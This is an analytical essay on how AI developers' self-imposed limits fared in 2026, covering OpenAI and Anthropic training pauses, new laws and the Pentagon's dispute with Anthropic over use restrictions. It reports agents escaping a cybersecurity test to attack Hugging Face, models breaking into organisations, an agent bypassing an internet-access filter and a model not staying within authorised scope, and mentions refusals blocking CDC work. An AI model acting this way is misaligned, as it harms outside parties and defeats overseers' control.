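For three years before July 2026, the argument about pausing was mostly hypothetical. That month, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to an investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI also found early signs that the cyberattack abilities of an unreleased model called Astra might reach "Critical", the top risk level in the company's framework.

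OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, explained that the company had responded by pausing two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and holding back its largest planned training run. The company also admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. New monitoring, which no regulator had required, is compulsory for its most capable training runs and adds about 20% to the computing they need. A run that used to take 100 days on a given set of chips would take about 120.

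At the same time, OpenAI began rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The existing framework required protections during development as well as before release for any model at the Critical level. OpenAI was therefore revising the rule just as it came to apply to a model, as Anthropic had done. Whether the revision tightened or loosened the rules matters more than its timing, and the monitoring requirement suggests that at least part of it tightened them.

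The August pause ended on 28 August, when OpenAI restarted the large training run, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with the most dangerous cyber abilities restricted. The framework delayed the model and changed the terms of its release but did not stop it.

Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. It stopped external cyber evaluations and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. By then, Anthropic had gone months without a general pledge to pause. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic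 ever paused for a long time at significant cost. A partial pause of a few weeks probably does not meet his test, but it shows that a developer may stop some work without having promised to.

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI halted that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, a much broader halt than the one in August. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI gave no end date and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

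Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of restraint among the AI developers, because OpenAI held the model back despite strong commercial reasons to release it and without a public disaster involving it.

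By mid-September President Trump had dismissed the idea of AI guardrails, and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" the technology, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. This political pressure for speed did not prevent the pauses. It may have shortened them, but there is no published evidence that it did.

All the training pauses followed an escape or a break-in. Under the frameworks, a pause was supposed to begin when a scheduled evaluation found a model over a threshold. No pause began that way, although signs that Astra might be Critical contributed to the one in August. The companies also had their own reasons to stop, because agents that attack outsiders expose a developer to lawsuits and frighten its customers, much as chemical accidents hurt the firms in the Responsible Care programme. A model that helps a stranger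 make a weapon months later puts less immediate pressure on its developer.

The companies decided what to pause, for how long and when to restart. At Hanwha's Daejeon works, the labour office made those decisions, and its stop order lasted about six months. Two weeks may have been enough for OpenAI to fix what it had found in August, but the incident of 20 September suggests that the underlying problem remained.

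### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's report *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps*.

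An external auditor with full access and the freedom to publish its findings would address the main weakness of the companies' frameworks. But a company that writes the standard it is audited against can pass by lowering that standard. The accord does not penalize firms that leave or ignore it. Responsible Care also began without explicit sanctions, and its members' record on pollution was poor.

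### What the law adds

In America, a California state law goes further. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They may change the framework but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1m for each violation.

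This is partway between a self-imposed limit and a licensed one, because the company still chooses the limit but the state can punish it for breaking the limit while it is in force. The law would not have prevented a revision like Anthropic's, because the company published the new text and its reasons, but it does make it riskier for a company to depart from its policy without saying so. Still, a $1m penalty is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, and the law gives no official the power to stop a training run, so the deterrent is mostly publicity.

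The two leading developers have also put their legal duties in separate documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework showing how its practices match California's law and the EU's code of practice, and kept its Preparedness Framework for internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. The separation makes legal sense, because a company that risks a fine for every ambitious promise will make fewer of them. But it probably makes the strictest promises the hardest for a state to enforce.

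New York's RAISE Act, which also requires safety frameworks from the largest developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026. Anthropic counts both state laws as a success for its original policy, because legislators turned a voluntary practice into a duty. The laws require developers to publish a framework but not to pause, and Anthropic will have been without its own pledge to pause for ten months when New York's law takes effect.

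The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026 with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. Because the limit is tied to turnover, it grows with the company, unlike California's $1m. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which is the closest thing to a stop order that any frontier developer faces.

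The EU has also relaxed part of the act under pressure to help its industry compete. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or controlling safety equipment in a machine. It delayed the main group of duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The law also added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery, which apply from 2 December 2026.

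With this postponement, the legislature openly relaxed legal limits shortly before the main duties were due to start. Being written into law did not protect these rules from the pressure that ended Anthropic's pledge, but it did make them slower to change. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval, while the EU needed a proposal, negotiations between its institutions and a public vote. The duties that matter most for catastrophic risks, those on the makers of the most powerful models, stayed on schedule.

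## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over use restrictions

Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026 without any official ordering it to. That same week, the Pentagon demanded that the company also lift its ban on military use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic refused. No other recorded dispute tests so directly whether a self-imposed AI limit can survive when a government buyer wants it removed.

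### Terms the Pentagon had already accepted

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m. It also gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The fullest public account of the relationship is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

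Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the policy also allowed weapons development. But it had always barred the two disputed uses, so the Pentagon accepted both restrictions when it signed the 2025 agreement and later asked to change those terms.

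Only the contract enforced these restrictions. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If an official had used Claude for a prohibited purpose, the company would probably never have found out.

### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Meanwhile Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, were exchanging polite emails and draft wording.

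Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. That label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they treat Claude as both too dangerous to use and essential.

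Two days later Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence. The formal letters, dated 3 March, reached the company on 4 March. That day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

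### The government's case

The government holds that elected authorities and the law, not vendors, decide how the armed forces use lawful tools. Voters choose the president, Congress can ban a practice, and courts can stop an illegal one, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Michael also argued in a memo of 2 March that a supplier insisting on limits beyond those in the law might leave a commander without a tool in the middle of an operation. As an example, he later stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a restriction.

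If that account is accurate, it is the government's best evidence, because a commander under fire can't wait to reach a company by phone. The other evidence is weaker. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had found that Claude refused some of its prompts, but the agency was using the commercial model rather than the government version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, which press reports filed by the company identified as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had then told the Pentagon he had no objection.

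But the principle does not depend on these incidents. "Mass surveillance" has no precise boundary, so the two sides could easily disagree about whether a particular search crosses it. Government lawyers would decide the question under the Pentagon's terms, whereas Anthropic's terms would make it a dispute with a supplier.

The Pentagon has also said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the restrictions would have had little practical effect, and the Pentagon was objecting to who gets to decide how Claude is used.

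### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave a different reason for each restriction. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the weapons uses it wanted to restrict. Language models make mistakes, and the risk rises when a model acts with little human supervision. In an email of 15 January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail and that Anthropic was not "second-guessing" how the Pentagon runs its operations.

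Anthropic argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. American agencies have bought people's location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. No agency has enough analysts to combine such records into a profile of everyone in the country, but an AI system might do it cheaply. Laws written when such profiling was impractical may not forbid it.

The reliability argument resembles a manufacturer's refusal to certify a crane above a certain load. The maker knows the product best, so the buyer has good reason to listen. But the argument weakens as models improve, and the Pentagon runs its own tests before it deploys each one. Better models do not weaken the surveillance argument, since greater accuracy would make mass surveillance more effective. However, the government's objection applies more strongly to this argument, because Anthropic was asking for a protection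 that Congress had not enacted.

The Pentagon's authority to decide what the armed forces do is compatible with a company's right to decide what it will sell. At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The harder question was whether it could also punish Anthropic for refusing.

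### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two statutes. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March while the case continued. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges interfering with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

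The final rulings also went in opposite directions. Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The table draws on Lin's order and two law firms' summaries of the appeal ruling, Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* and Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

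| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Missing procedural steps | Unlawful | Harmless error |
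| Milder alternatives | No sign that the Pentagon considered any | Pentagon had shown that none was available |
| Result | Permanent injunction | Designation stands |

The difference in wording explains much of the split. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to decline certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the statute made them irrelevant. The court also asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved.

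The courts also disagreed about motive, and some evidence supports each of them. Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit. But a ban on unrelated business between Anthropic and every military contractor did nothing to secure reliable software, and it came a day after Amodei's public refusal. Most plausibly, Anthropic's refusal of the term started the dispute, and the publicity made the punishment harsher.

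Lin was more convincing on the technology than the D.C. Circuit majority. She found that the use restrictions were "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce through software. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority held that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system built on Claude might fail when needed. A future model could contain a refusal that the Pentagon's tests miss. But every AI supplier trains its models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. By then it had also dropped its claim that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation.

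Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the 2018 act for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own wording indicated a different kind of threat.

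Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The request was still pending on 20 November, and the designation appeared to be in force at the start of December.

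### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after Hegseth had cut Anthropic off. It soon published parts of the contract, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, the permission Anthropic had refused to give. OpenAI still says it has red lines much like Anthropic's, against mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons.

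The contract's safeguard on weapons depends mainly on existing law and policy. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban them. OpenAI says the contract fixes the rules as they stood when it signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the restriction by rewriting its directive.

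For surveillance, OpenAI also relied on existing law at first. Within days, after heavy criticism, it added wording that explicitly bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. This is closer to Anthropic's restriction, although the word "intentional" could still permit an agency to collect data on Americans while looking for something else.

OpenAI also has technical controls: it provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and keeps staff with security clearances involved. In one respect this is stronger than what Anthropic had, because a filter can block a prompt that a contract could only forbid. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer. Outsiders cannot test his claim, because neither the full contract nor the filters are public.

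The D.C. Circuit's ruling may make technical controls harder to keep. A filter that blocks an official's request limits a model's function at least as much as Anthropic's training does. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use the 2018 act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. OpenAI's filters therefore depend partly on the Pentagon's willingness to tolerate them.

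Less is known about the terms that Google and Elon Musk's xAI accepted. Hegseth's January order covers every Pentagon contract for AI services, so both companies should face the same "any lawful use" clause. A group of OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

### Going to another supplier

Anthropic kept the restrictions in its own terms and never signed the clause, even though it stood to lose far more than the contract. Brunner Mond, by comparison, objected to making TNT at Silvertown but then complied. However, the Pentagon did not need Anthropic to give in, because it could buy from companies that had accepted the clause.

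This is supplier substitution, in which a buyer avoids one firm's limit by going to a firm without it. The effect resembles a bypass, except that the government changes the seller rather than the law or the regulator. A limit imposed through licensing is much less vulnerable to substitution, because a rule for all explosives plants also binds the next plant the government turns to.

A rough calculation shows how quickly substitution weakens a self-imposed limit. Suppose four other companies could supply the Pentagon, and each has an 80% chance of insisting on Anthropic's two restrictions. If they decide independently, the chance that all four insist is

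0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

If Anthropic's treatment frightens the four companies and lowers each one's chance of refusing to 50%, the chance that all four refuse is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. These numbers are invented, and the companies watch each other, so they might also hold out together. Still, the limit holds only if all of them refuse, because the Pentagon needs just one good supplier.

The Pentagon needed time to replace Claude. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, and the Pentagon gave itself about six months to remove Claude. It later worked towards a deadline of 30 September. A supplier with something unique is also harder to shut out. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities, and the White House was soon discussing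 ways to work with the company. News reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using the model. But the agencies wanted Mythos for work that Anthropic was willing to allow, so their interest did not test the two restrictions again.

OpenAI gave the Pentagon broader permission to use its models than Anthropic would. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used any company's model for mass surveillance of Americans or to run a fully autonomous weapon. Such uses would probably be classified, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak reason to think they haven't happened.

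### What refusal cost

The original agreement was worth at most $100m a year on average. Anthropic told the court that if all the government's measures took full effect, it could lose multiple billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, including 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. Even a $2bn loss would be at least 20 times the agreement's yearly value. Most of the threat therefore came from the ban on contractors, which went far beyond the work in dispute.

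The actual loss was probably much smaller. Before Lin's first ruling, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and one partner had switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Lin blocked the widest measures within a month. The government later cited reports of Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the designation had done no harm, but those reports covered April and June, when the injunction was already protecting the company.

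By late 2026 Anthropic had lost the Pentagon's business and contractors' Pentagon work, but it still had access to civilian agencies and to contractors' other work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government had to win only once to create risks for everyone who relies on Claude in federal work. A contractor may decide it is simpler to use another model for everything than to keep Claude out of some projects.

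A smaller company might not have been able to refuse. Anthropic could afford a long fight in two courts, and most of its customers had no connection to the military. Trade groups for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. If that fear leads other developers to drop restrictions before anyone asks them to, there will be no lawsuit or ultimatum to study.

### Restrictions on use and limits on building

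The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what a customer could do with a model that already existed. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to train a more dangerous model, skip an evaluation or weaken the security around its weights. The dispute is therefore poor evidence of how Anthropic would behave if a government demanded faster development. A developer that pauses training can lose its position with every customer, whereas one that refuses a single customer loses that customer's business.

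The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still apply to the safeguards in a safety framework. Developers train models to refuse help with biological weapons, and those refusals sometimes also block legitimate researchers. The majority counted the refusals at the CDC as evidence of risk, even though Anthropic had resolved them. By that reasoning, an agency could treat a safeguard against misuse as a supply chain risk if it interfered with official work. A version of the model made for the agency would usually be a simpler solution, and Anthropic was already supplying such versions to the Pentagon when the dispute began.
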